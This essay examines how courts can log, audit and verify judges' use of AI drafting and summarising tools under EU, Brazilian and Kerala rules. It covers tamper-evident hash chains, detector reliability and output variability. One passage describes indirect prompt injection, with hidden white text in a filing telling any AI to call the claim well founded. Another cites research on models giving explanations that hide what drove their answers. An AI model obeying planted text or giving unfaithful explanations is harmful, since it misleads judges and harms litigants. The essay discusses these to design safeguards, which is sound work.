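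Providers are the first to decide whether a court tool is exempt. A provider who thinks it is must document that assessment before selling the tool, register the tool in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified the registration but kept the duties to document and register. Even an exempt tool would therefore appear in a register, but nobody would have to log what judges did with it.

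### Logs, notices and explanations under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, let the provider monitor the product after selling it, and let the deployer monitor its operation. They may also help someone find out how a particular ruling came about, but they are designed for product safety.

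The Act also leaves the content of logs fairly open. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, article 12 requires logs to show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For court tools, it requires only that traceability suit the system's purpose, so a supplier could argue that a log with times and error messages is enough.

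Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may not be long enough for an appeal. Competent authorities can obtain the provider's logs by a reasoned request and must treat them as confidential. Courts must also monitor the system's performance, assign trained people to oversee it, and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. As public authorities, they may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

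The Act differs most from the rules in Brazil and Kerala in what it offers individuals. Under article 26(11), a deployer that uses one of these systems to make, or help make, decisions about individuals must tell them that they are subject to it. Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law may make exceptions.

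The judge's written reasons already give a litigant the main elements of the decision, so the right adds an explanation of the system's role. But the words "on the basis of the output" may considerably weaken the right. A judge who decided the café case first and then asked for a draft could reply that the decision did not rest on the output. The Colombian Constitutional Court faced the same problem of timing and accepted the judge's word. Under the AI Act, a log with times and prompts could be used to check such a reply, if the supplier had chosen to record them.

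None of these duties applies to court tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Latvijas Banka's guide gives the same date for the whole annex, which includes court tools. According to the amending regulation, the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. Until the duties apply, a litigant in an EU court who wants a log, a notice or an explanation has to rely on national rules or data protection law.

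### A chatbot that one judge opens

Suppose that after December 2027 a judge in an EU country opens a general chatbot and asks whether the claim on the first invoice is out of time. Point 8 describes this kind of legal assistance, but the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a general assistant does not usually intend it for judges, so the chatbot would probably not be high-risk when the judge opened it, and the duties on logs, notices and explanations would not apply.

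Under article 25, however, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If asking a legal question were enough to do this, the judge or the court would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software that someone else built. The original company might not have to help, since the Act excuses companies that have clearly specified that their system should not be made high-risk.

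This seems too large a consequence for asking one question. The Act has a separate concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for using a system outside its purpose, which suggests that misuse alone doesn't change that purpose. The argument is much stronger if a court buys licences, writes instructions for analysing cases with the chatbot and gives it to all its judges. The court has then plausibly given the chatbot a new purpose, and would probably have to meet a provider's duties.

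The Act's exclusion for private use doesn't apply when a judge uses AI to decide cases, because it covers only personal, non-professional activity.

If this reading is right, the law will be strictest on systems that companies build and test for courts, and will leave the chatbot on a judge's own laptop largely unregulated. Some court administrators might even prefer not to buy such systems. National rules have to address this gap, as Spain's do by forbidding judges to put case-file material into public chatbots.

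### The unpaid invoices under each set of rules

The table uses the café case, in which the judge signed a draft that relied on a non-existent judgment, to show how much of a record would exist afterwards. It assumes that a judge in Kerala, who would have broken the ban by asking for the draft, would still make the entry that the policy requires.

| Rules | Record if the judge used the court's tool | Who could see it | Record if the judge used a private chatbot |
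|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A label showing that AI was involved, and the prompts if the court keeps them | The court and its auditors. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders can read audit reports | At most, the judge's report of using such a tool |
| Kerala | An entry with the tool and the method of checking | The court. The guidelines name no other reader | Only what the judge enters |
| EU, from 2 December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months, and a notice to the café owner | The court, the provider if it holds the logs, and authorities on request. The café owner may ask for an explanation | Probably none |

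The wholesaler lost the first invoice because of the false judgment. Under all three sets of rules, the wholesaler's lawyer would still find the error by looking up the case. The record becomes useful after that, when the court wants to know which other rulings the tool helped to write. Brazil's label would be enough if it identified the tool, and Kerala's entries would be enough if the judges had filled them in. The EU's logs might be the most detailed, or might contain little more than dates.

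The EU's notice may not reach the party that the tool's mistake harmed. Article 26(11) covers only natural persons. If the harmed wholesaler is a company and the café owner is in business under her own name, the court would have to tell her about the tool but not the wholesaler.

The café owner also wants to know whether the judge disbelieved her about the cash before or after reading the draft. A Brazilian label with no times or prompts would not help her, and neither would Kerala's entry. In the EU she could at least ask what role the tool played, and the answer could be checked against the logs if the court had kept them and they included the prompts.

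If the judge used a private chatbot, an investigator would have to start by asking the judge. A judge in Kerala who admitted it would be admitting a breach of the policy. In Brazil, using one might not be a breach if the court offered no tool of its own and the judge had met the other conditions, so a judge there might answer more frankly.

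## Can written reasons show what the AI contributed?

Readers can sometimes see in a ruling how software influenced it, depending on whether the tool invented something, left something out, or suggested an answer before the judge had one. If they always could, courts would not need the records that Brazil, Kerala and the EU require. Chubut's high court came close to assuming that they can when it limited review to the reasons expressed in the ruling.

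### Invented, omitted and suggested

An invented citation is the easiest error to find because a lawyer can look it up. Finding an invented fact takes a little longer because the reader has to know the case file.

Identifying facts that AI invented doesn't show how much they influenced a ruling. In October 2026 an American appeals court criticised a federal judge for cutting AI-invented facts out of an order without explaining why the order should still stand. The Legal 500's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) quotes the passage. Readers could see what was false in the order, but they couldn't tell whether the judge would have granted it without the invented facts.

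An omission leaves nothing in the ruling to look up, so a reader can notice it only by comparing the ruling with the whole file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) for 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled against people who hadn't answered the claim. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim that came too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

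Court staff review these cases by hand, in about four minutes each, so these were human mistakes. An omission by a machine would be no easier to see. Checking 188 cases also took roughly 130 hours, because at least three law students read each file of about 55 pages, and each reading took 14 minutes on average. The same court receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year.

The influence of an AI draft that the judge read before deciding is the hardest to find, because the ruling may have no defect. The citations can be real, the evidence complete, and the judge sincerely convinced of every word. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions cheaper to produce and often "less deliberative", but an opinion written with little deliberation can still read like a careful one. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee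 of New York's courts has concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Most of the rules described so far make a similar distinction, but a reader of the finished ruling cannot tell whether the judge delegated only the drafting.

### One message in a tenancy dispute

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for 900 euros of unpaid rent. The tenant replies that the boiler broke down and the landlord told her she could have it repaired and deduct the cost, which she did. She has no lawyer, and she hands in a printout of 240 messages without marking any of them. In one, dated 14 February, the landlord wrote, "Fine, get it fixed and take it off the rent."

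The judge has an AI tool summarise the messages. The summary covers the tenant's complaints, the landlord's promises to send a plumber and a quarrel in March, but it leaves out the message of 14 February. The judge reads only the summary, decides for the landlord and writes the ruling without further help from the tool. The ruling includes the sentence "The correspondence contains no agreement to a deduction."

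| What someone examines | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling | The judge found no agreement | Whether that is true |
| The ruling and the file | The message exists, so the judge's sentence is false | Whether the judge missed the message or misread it |
| The ruling, the file and the stored summary | The summary left the message out | Whether the judge also opened the messages |

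The tenant can appeal without the stored summary if she finds the message and points to it. Supporters of the first view can therefore fairly say their system handles this case, provided that somebody helps her.

Her position would be much worse if the judge had used slightly different wording, such as "The court is not persuaded that the landlord agreed to a deduction." That finding is compatible with the message, since a judge could read "take it off the rent" as sarcasm or as a reference to another repair. An appeal court would probably leave it alone unless it saw the stored summary.

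The summary could also protect the judge. If it had quoted the message in full, the tenant could hardly argue that the judge didn't know about it, and her complaint would be limited to what the landlord meant.

### How far people follow a machine's advice

The importance of omitted evidence and early drafts depends partly on how readily judges depart from a machine's output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on real judges, most of which concerns risk scores such as COMPAS that predict reoffending or missed court dates. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, compared pretrial decisions made with and without a score called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who had the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of missed reoffenders and false alarms did not differ significantly from those of judges without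 it.

Other researchers found that judges often override such scores, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that their influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and that the effects on decisions have been modest at most.

This evidence is fairly good for scores but much weaker for drafts and summaries. A score is one number on one question, and a judge who ignores it still has the file. A judge who reads a summary instead of the file can't correct an omission they don't know about. A draft also supplies the arguments. The Dutch study of appeals against traffic fines suggests that tools closer to the legal work may have more influence.

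The second half of the Los Angeles project is the experiment closest to how a court reads files. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 debt files, with up to ten minutes per file. The students had to decide whether each file met seven legal requirements. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with a short explanation and the passages it relied on.

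Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But on several requirements, they accepted some wrong recommendations where students without the assistant got the answer right.

The assistant's design probably explains part of the result. Before writing a recommendation, the model selects quotations from the file, and a separate step confirms that each one appears there. This should prevent invented quotations, and a user can check a highlighted passage in seconds. The design protects less against omissions, because the assistant retrieves only four or ten pages for each question. The developers found that it rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to build it. In the tenancy dispute, though, a judge could check every passage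 the assistant cited and still never see the date 14 February.

Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing. In another experiment, 59 law students wrote legal documents much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality, but the experiment did not test whether the AI's text had changed what the students thought. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design shapes how judges use such text, and the contrast between highlights and summaries supports their argument.

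Anchoring is the tendency of a starting figure or suggestion to pull a later judgment towards it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that it affects legal experts even when the figure is clearly irrelevant. A draft that already awards the landlord 900 euros is a far more plausible starting point than a roll of the dice, so it may influence the judge more, though a judge can also check a draft for errors.

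### Does deciding first help?

The obvious remedy is for judges to make up their minds before they consult the tool. Evidence on whether this works comes from other professions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before they saw the tool's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected some good advice as well as bad.

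A laboratory study of predictions about reoffending, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, is consistent with this. Participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Neither study involved judges working with drafts, so we can't use them to put a figure on how much deciding first protects a ruling.

The point at which the decision is made is also less clear in a ruling than in an X-ray reading. Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge, told Wu that once he has a draft he can "plus it up with relevant facts and additional case law or findings". A judge who works this way has settled the outcome before seeing the draft, but not all of the reasons. If the added facts favoured the other side, the judge would have to discard a finished draft to change the ruling.

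A reader can't tell from the ruling whether the judge decided before or after consulting the AI, and the Colombian Constitutional Court had to rely on the judge's own account.

### When the tool explains its own answer

If a judge asks the tool why it recommends a result, the reply usually looks like a legal argument, but it may not describe what produced the recommendation. In a 2023 study cited by Worledge and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A, then justified wrong answers with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

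Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better on that test. But a judge who reads a single explanation cannot tell whether it is accurate.

One can reasonably argue that written reasons need not show what the AI contributed. They have never been a record of how the judge reached the decision. A judge may distrust a tenant because she was rude to the court clerk but record only respectable grounds, and the law relies on those grounds. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, write that each step of a decision must be justifiable and open to scrutiny by the parties, the appeal courts and the public. On this view, a judge who has checked each step of a model's argument may adopt it as freely as one from a lawyer's brief.

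That seems right for arguments about the law, which the judge can check in the law reports, but less so for facts. Linna and Linna point out that a model trained on legal texts is no better placed to settle a factual question, such as where somebody was on a given evening. If the tool generates an explanation that it reviewed all 240 messages and found no agreement, the judge may take this for a report of a search, but can verify it only by reading the messages.

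The tool's explanation also cannot assure the judge that nothing improper affected the recommendation. Suppose the judge's question described the tenant as "the defaulting party", and this wording biased the answer. The explanation would probably cover the lease and the messages but omit the effect of the wording. If the judge then copied it into the ruling, the reasons would describe neither the judge's thinking nor the cause of the tool's answer. If the judge had composed the reasons, someone could at least question the judge about them.

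Researchers can find such hidden influences by changing the input and comparing the outputs. Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 files with names that people associate with different races and genders, and ran each file eight times. The assistant's accuracy differed between groups by less than one percentage point, which no explanation from the model could have established. The method needs many cases and repeated runs, so a court could test a tool with it before adopting it, but the tenant could not use it on her own ruling.

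Explanations can also increase over-reliance. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations, and others in which over-reliance fell when the explanation let users check the answer against evidence. A judge would therefore do better to ask the tool which messages bear on the deduction than why the landlord should win.

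### Detecting AI text after the fact

If AI writing left recognisable traces, courts could examine suspicious rulings later and perhaps do without logs. Human readers, however, are bad at recognising AI writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) summarises several studies in which people identified AI text with 50% to 55% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study, readers correctly identified 67% of the human texts but only 32% of the AI texts.

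Software does better. Pangram, a commercial detector, classifies each passage of a document and returns the share classified as AI-generated. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran it on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, scored close to zero. By 2026 the average share was 5% in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. None of the ten was a court. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention an informal analysis of American federal court opinions from March 2026, by Denain of the research group Epoch AI, but give no figures from it.

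The better-documented estimates of AI use in courts concern what litigants file. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy randomly sampled 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The rise is too steep to be due to sampling chance, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to the study, partly because it considers AI detection "a suspect research method".

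The one flagged complaint from before 2023 gives a rough false-alarm rate of one in 800, since hardly anyone was drafting lawsuits with AI then. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. If judges in one court issued 1,000 rulings, drafted 20 of them with AI, and the detector caught 15 of those, a 0.7% false-alarm rate would mean that it also flagged about seven rulings the judges wrote themselves. Nearly a third of the flagged rulings would then be false alarms, and nobody could tell from the score which ones.

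The real position may be worse, because a detector's results depend on its settings. In November 2026 Stanford researchers published a study of civil complaints in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. According to La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same batch, depending on how the researchers configured it. The columnist blames the narrow vocabulary and stock phrases of legal writing, which give a detector few clues. Rulings share both features. He also expects parties to use detector scores as a new way to delay trials.

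Different versions of a detector can also disagree. The Pew Research Center compared two versions of Pangram on web pages and found that they agreed in 96% of cases. Most of that agreement would be expected by chance, however, because both versions put most pages in a single class. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

Even a correct score would not show how the judge used AI, which is what matters for a ruling. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) explains that detectors struggle to distinguish machine-written text from human text that a machine polished. That difference is central to the law, since Birss's consistency check on a finished judgment is harmless but having a chatbot resolve the defence's objections is not. Language coverage is also uneven, and only some commercial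 tools exist for Swedish. A careful judge could also paraphrase the draft, which defeats some detectors.

So detection can't replace a record of what happened in a particular case, but it could help check whether a court's records are complete. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest comparing detector results with the lists of AI uses that government agencies must publish, and they warn against confident claims about single documents. A Brazilian auditor could do much the same with rulings. If a court's system had labelled 2% of its rulings as AI-assisted, while the detector's estimate for all of them had risen from almost nothing before 2023 to 15%, the auditor would have good reason to ask about unrecorded use of private chatbots. The auditor could make this comparison without accusing any individual judge or relying on the court's own log being accurate.

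An AI-text detector misses AI use that leaves no text in the ruling. Hardly any of the American federal judges surveyed used AI to draft their rulings, but 7.3% used it to summarise text or audio and 5.5% to prepare timelines, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). The judge in the tenancy dispute also used AI to summarise but wrote every sentence of the ruling, so even a perfect detector would return a score of zero, and the message of 14 February would still be missing.

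## What a log must hold and what an audit of it could find

Some uses of AI leave no text in a court's rulings, so a court that wants to know about them has to record them as they happen. How much it can find out later depends on how much it recorded. For most uses, Brazil's rules require little more than a label. CEPEJ wants courts to keep the prompts and outputs too.

### The fields of a full record

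Peralta (2026), in *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes*, proposes a minimum standard for legal work with AI. Someone reconstructing the work later should be able to tell which system was used, for what task, on what material, with which sources or databases, under what limits or permissions, and with what human intervention.

The table below turns these questions into fields, filled in for the café case as if the judge had used a court tool that recorded everything.

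| Field | Entry in the café case | What an investigator could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and user | The wholesaler's claim, the judge's account | Finding the record and knowing whom to ask |
| Time | Request at 9:14 on Tuesday, signature at 11:30 | Putting the steps in order |
| Tool and model version | The court's drafting tool, version 3.2 | Finding other rulings that the same version helped to write |
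| Settings | Case-law search off, the court's standing instructions of 1 March | Explaining why the tool cited a case without looking it up |
| Prompt | A statement that the second invoice is unpaid and the first claim too late, with a request for reasons | Seeing whether the judge asked for a decision or a draft |
| Documents supplied | The claim, the defence and the transcript | Checking what the tool could have taken into account |
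| Output | The whole draft, with the invented receipt and the invented judgment | Tracing an error to the tool |
| What the judge kept | Everything except the sentence about the receipt | Seeing how much the judge corrected |
| Checks | A clerk compared the facts with the file, and nobody looked up the judgment | Finding the step that failed |

The settings matter because a court's tool may add standing instructions to whatever the judge types, for example to keep the reasons short or to rely only on supreme court judgments. Judges may never see these instructions, and an administrator who edits them changes every judge's drafts at once. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep each version of such instructions and record who approved a change and on what conditions. A court would need these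 records as well as a record of each use. If an instruction approved on 28 February made drafts worse in March, the entries for individual cases might all look normal.

The field for documents should cover everything the tool received, including passages it retrieved from a database on its own. One reason is what Peralta calls indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in a document as if its user had typed them. A party to a lawsuit could add a line in white letters on a white page, telling any AI system to describe the claim as well founded. The judge wouldn't see the line, but the tool would process it. An investigator could find the line if the log kept the text the tool received, but would have no reason to look for it if the log kept only the file's name.

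Software can compare the AI's output with the signed ruling and log what the judge kept, which takes none of the judge's time. This works well for copied sentences but misses conclusions that the judge adopted and reworded.

The field for checks is the least reliable because people have to fill it in. Peralta argues that validation should include confirming the sources, comparing the facts with the file and looking for omissions, and that correcting a draft's style or reading it superficially does not count. A tick next to "verified" would not show whether anyone had done these checks. An entry for each citation that records who looked it up, when and in which database is much better, because a colleague can repeat the search. It still wouldn't show whether anyone had looked for evidence the draft had omitted.

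### What a bare label leaves out

Courts can choose something between a bare label and a full record. The next table compares three levels of detail.

| Question | "AI used" | "AI used", with tool, version and time | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the judge use the court's tool in this case? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which other rulings did the same version help to write? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the judge ask for a decision or for a draft? | No | No | Usually |
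| Did the invented judgment come from the tool? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the tool leave out evidence that the ruling overlooks? | No | No | Yes |
| Did anyone look up the citations? | No | No | Only if the record includes checks |
| Did the judge read the draft before signing? | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The middle level is a good compromise. It lets an audit answer the main question about repeated errors, and it reveals nothing about a case except that the judge used a certain tool at a certain time. A court nervous about storing prompts could start there.

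Answering questions about a single ruling requires a log of the prompt, the outputs and the documents supplied, not just a label saying that AI was used. In the Chubut robbery case, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel spent much of its judgment trying to work out what one leftover line meant. With the prompt and the outputs, its judges could have seen whether "re-edited" referred to Richeri's own text or to an earlier answer from the chatbot, and what the "citations" had been. The documents supplied would have shown whether the chatbot had been given information about Payalef's earlier conviction.

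A full log would also have protected Richeri if he had only asked for better wording of his own finished text.

### Asking the tool again

A court that kept the prompt but not the output may have difficulty recovering the output by running the prompt again, as *In re Weber* (2024) illustrates. In that case, a New York court had to decide whether a trustee had mismanaged a trust. An expert witness, Charles Ranson, had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of the losses, but couldn't recall what he had typed or state which sources Copilot had relied on.

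The court itself then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what 250,000 dollars invested in a certain fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were 949,070.97 dollars, 948,209.63 dollars and a little more than 951,000 dollars. They differ by only about 0.3%, but the court thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

That may be a harsh standard for an estimate, but the variation matters more to anyone trying to reconstruct what happened. Nobody could say which of the three answers, if any, was closest to what Ranson had seen. In a draft ruling, such variation could determine whether the invented judgment appears. If an investigator reran the café prompt and got a draft without it, this would not show that the judge's draft had also lacked it.

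An auditor who knows the exact prompt and the model's name may still not be able to reproduce the output. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had language models rank ten candidates, then sent byte-identical requests the next day. They had set a minimum agreement of 0.99 between the two days' rankings in advance, but measured only 0.78. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed no better than repeats on different days (0.805 against 0.800), so the delay was not the cause. They found similar variation at all four providers they tested.

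The answers vary partly because of how providers run the models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the results of its arithmetic differ very slightly depending on what else it is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word. The provider's response does not include any of this information. In Zhu and Zhang's main experiments, the answers changed while every technical detail they recorded stayed constant.

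A court might run the model on its own server to avoid this. Zhu and Zhang tried it with software designed to give the same result regardless of what other requests the server was handling. It helped when the server was quiet, but disagreement rose more than eightfold when the server was busy.

Their ranking task was unusually sensitive because the candidates were so close, and they do not claim that 0.78 applies to other kinds of work. A model asked to draft reasons for a given outcome will probably reach that outcome every time. But an investigator often needs a detail, such as one citation or one omitted message, and details vary from run to run.

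Suppliers also replace old models with new ones. A model can easily be withdrawn before an appeal ends, and no one can then rerun it, so courts must store each output when the tool produces it.

Even the version number in a log is only the supplier's claim, and a supplier could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it names. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check. The supplier publishes a digital fingerprint of its model and keeps some of the numbers the model computes for each answer, about one kilobyte for each word or part of a word. Auditors send ordinary-looking requests, then reveal who they are and demand proof that the named model produced the answers. Because they have to ask immediately, the method can deter suppliers from substituting models in general, but it can't establish which model wrote a particular draft last year.

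Rerunning prompts is still useful for testing a tool. An auditor could run the stored prompt from the café case fifty times on the same version and count how often the tool invents a judgment. If it did so in forty runs, the court should look for similar inventions in other rulings. The auditor could also change one detail, such as a party's name, and compare the answers, as Worledge and colleagues did with debt files. Stored prompts suit these tests because they show what judges really ask.

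### Showing that nobody has changed the record

A record that the court can quietly edit is weak evidence in a complaint about the court. A hash chain makes later editing detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding a second text with the same value is not feasible. In a hash chain, the system computes each record's value from the record itself and the value before it:

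h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the value for record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log for the café case has three records. The values in the table are invented, and they are shortened because the common function SHA-256 gives 64 characters.

| Record | Value when the system wrote it | Value after someone alters record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge requests and receives the draft | 4f9a | 4f9a |
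| 2. A clerk checks the facts but not the citations | c27e | 5b13 |
| 3. The judge signs the ruling | 81d0 | e6a4 |

After the wholesaler complains, someone changes record 2 to make it look as if the clerk also checked the citations. The altered record gives 5b13 instead of the stored c27e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. The forger can replace c27e with 5b13, but record 3 depends on record 2's value, so it now gives e6a4 instead of the stored 81d0.

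If the forger replaces that too, the chain is consistent again, and recalculating it does not reveal the forgery. Only someone who wrote down 81d0 before the change can detect it. The same is true if somebody deletes record 3, because the first two records still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor has the latest value from another source.

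The court should therefore regularly send the latest value to someone who does not control the log. The bar association would be a sensible choice, since its members would want to know about a forgery, and the court could also print the value in the official gazette. The recipient learns nothing about any case, because nobody can work backwards from 81d0 to the records. One value a day would cover every record made up to that point. Someone could still alter that day's records before the value went out, so a court worried about this could send it every hour.

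In Chubut, the high court writes the rules on AI, supervises the judges and hears the appeals. If it also kept the log and the only copy of the latest value, litigants would have to trust it completely.

A chain also can't correct a record that was false from the start. If the clerk had entered on Tuesday morning that they had checked the citations, the chain would preserve that false statement.

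### What researchers have built and tested

Ojewale and colleagues describe a three-part design. The first part automatically records events from the software that trains and runs a model, and collects decisions that people enter, such as an approval or a permitted exception to a rule. The second stores the events in order in a hash chain that the system can only add to. The third lets an auditor verify and filter the chain, for instance to see every event involving one model between two dates. Each event has a common set of fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event and the model, and may have a digital signature.

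They built a small program library as a proof of concept. It writes one event per line to a file, and a checking function recalculates the chain and reports where the first mismatch occurs. They illustrate the design with two imagined incidents, one involving a bank's mortgage assistant and the other involving software that drafts medical notes. The library shows that a basic audit trail is fairly easy to add to existing software. But they report no measurements of its speed, and they did not test whether auditors who use such a trail reach correct conclusions, which they say future research should do.

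A court should also check what the library records when someone uses a model. By default, it can store hashes of the request and the answer, with a short preview that the operator may black out. The hash could confirm that a party's copy of the judge's draft was genuine, but nobody could read the draft from the log. Such a log is hardly more useful than a label for answering questions about a single ruling.

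Nakrani (2026) measured a similar system in *AuditWeave*. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an unprotected list. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 random trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and the check detected every alteration.

As Nakrani notes, the perfect score follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the program has no bugs. They do not cover an attacker who controls the storage and recalculates every hash, which Nakrani leaves to future work. The timings are more useful to courts, because they show that protecting a log adds almost nothing to the seconds a judge already waits for an answer.

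### How much space and for how long

Storage is not much of an obstacle either. If a court issues 10,000 rulings a year and judges use the tool 40 times for each, the log would record 400,000 uses a year. At 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words, for each prompt and its output, that comes to 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

These figures are only illustrative. Among other things, they leave out the data recorded alongside the text, such as times, hashes and versions. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which tested audit records for systems that pass requests between several models, measured about 1.2 to 2.2 kilobytes per request without the text. At the upper figure, the court would need another 0.9 gigabytes of storage.

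The other omission is the documents that judges upload. If each use included a 55-page file (the average length in the Los Angeles debt study) with about 3 kilobytes of text a page, storing a copy every time would take 66 gigabytes a year. That is still little, though scanned pages would need far more. The court already has the file, so the log can store its hash instead of another copy. The hash would prove which version the tool received, if the court keeps that version.

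The EU's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is too short. If a log of Richeri's AI use had existed and the court had kept it for six months from his ruling of 4 June 2025, it would have expired on 4 December 2025. The Esquel chamber held its hearing on 30 September and decided on 15 October, so it could have consulted the log. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut decided on 13 March 2026, 99 days after the log would have expired. The original appeal was still pending at the end of September 2026, almost sixteen months after Richeri's ruling.

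Any fixed retention period will be too short for some cases. It would be safer for a court to keep the full record until nobody can appeal any more, and to stop any scheduled deletion when someone files an appeal or a complaint. The retention period should also start from the ruling, not from when the judge used the AI, because a judge may use it to summarise the evidence long before signing.

### Stored prompts as a new danger

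The main reason to delete records is the sensitive material in the prompts, rather than the storage space they take up. Prompts can include medical reports, children's names and things that no case file contains, such as a judge's request for arguments against a view that the judge later abandoned. In the past, judges mostly threw away their discarded notes, but someone who broke into an archive of prompts could read all of this for every case in the court.

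Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal information as possible in logs, and they prefer data about events to the raw text. They also warn that organisations could use logs to watch their workers. Keeping so little text is sensible for a bank with millions of chats, but a court that does so strictly loses the prompt and the output, which an investigator of a single ruling needs most.

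Storing the text outside the chain solves part of the problem. The chain would contain only a hash of each prompt and output, and the court would keep the text in an encrypted store with its own deletion date. The court could then delete the text and leave the chain intact. Nakrani's system can already refer to source documents in this way. The CNJ requires suppliers to offer the option of deleting the prompt history, and this arrangement would let a Brazilian court use that option without losing the evidence that a use took place.

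A hash doesn't reveal a long text, but someone can guess a short one and check the guess against the hash. If a prompt only asked whether a named witness was lying, a person who suspected this could hash a few likely wordings and look for a match. The court can prevent this by adding a random number to the text before hashing it, keeping the number secret, and deleting it with the text.

A court could then keep the log's full content until appeals end, and the tool, version and time for many years. This would limit its ability to investigate old rulings. If a fault in a tool came to light after five years, the court could still list the rulings the tool helped to write, but would have to read each one to see whether the fault had affected it.

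### How many rulings an auditor must read

Complaints and appeals reveal only some errors, so an auditor should also read rulings chosen at random and compare them with their files. Rarer faults require a larger sample. If a share p of rulings is faulty, a random sample of n rulings has a (1 − p)^n chance of containing no faulty ones. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated security audits, with p as the chance that one audit detects the problem.

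For a random sample of n rulings to have at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, where p is the share of rulings that are faulty. That takes 299 rulings if 1% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

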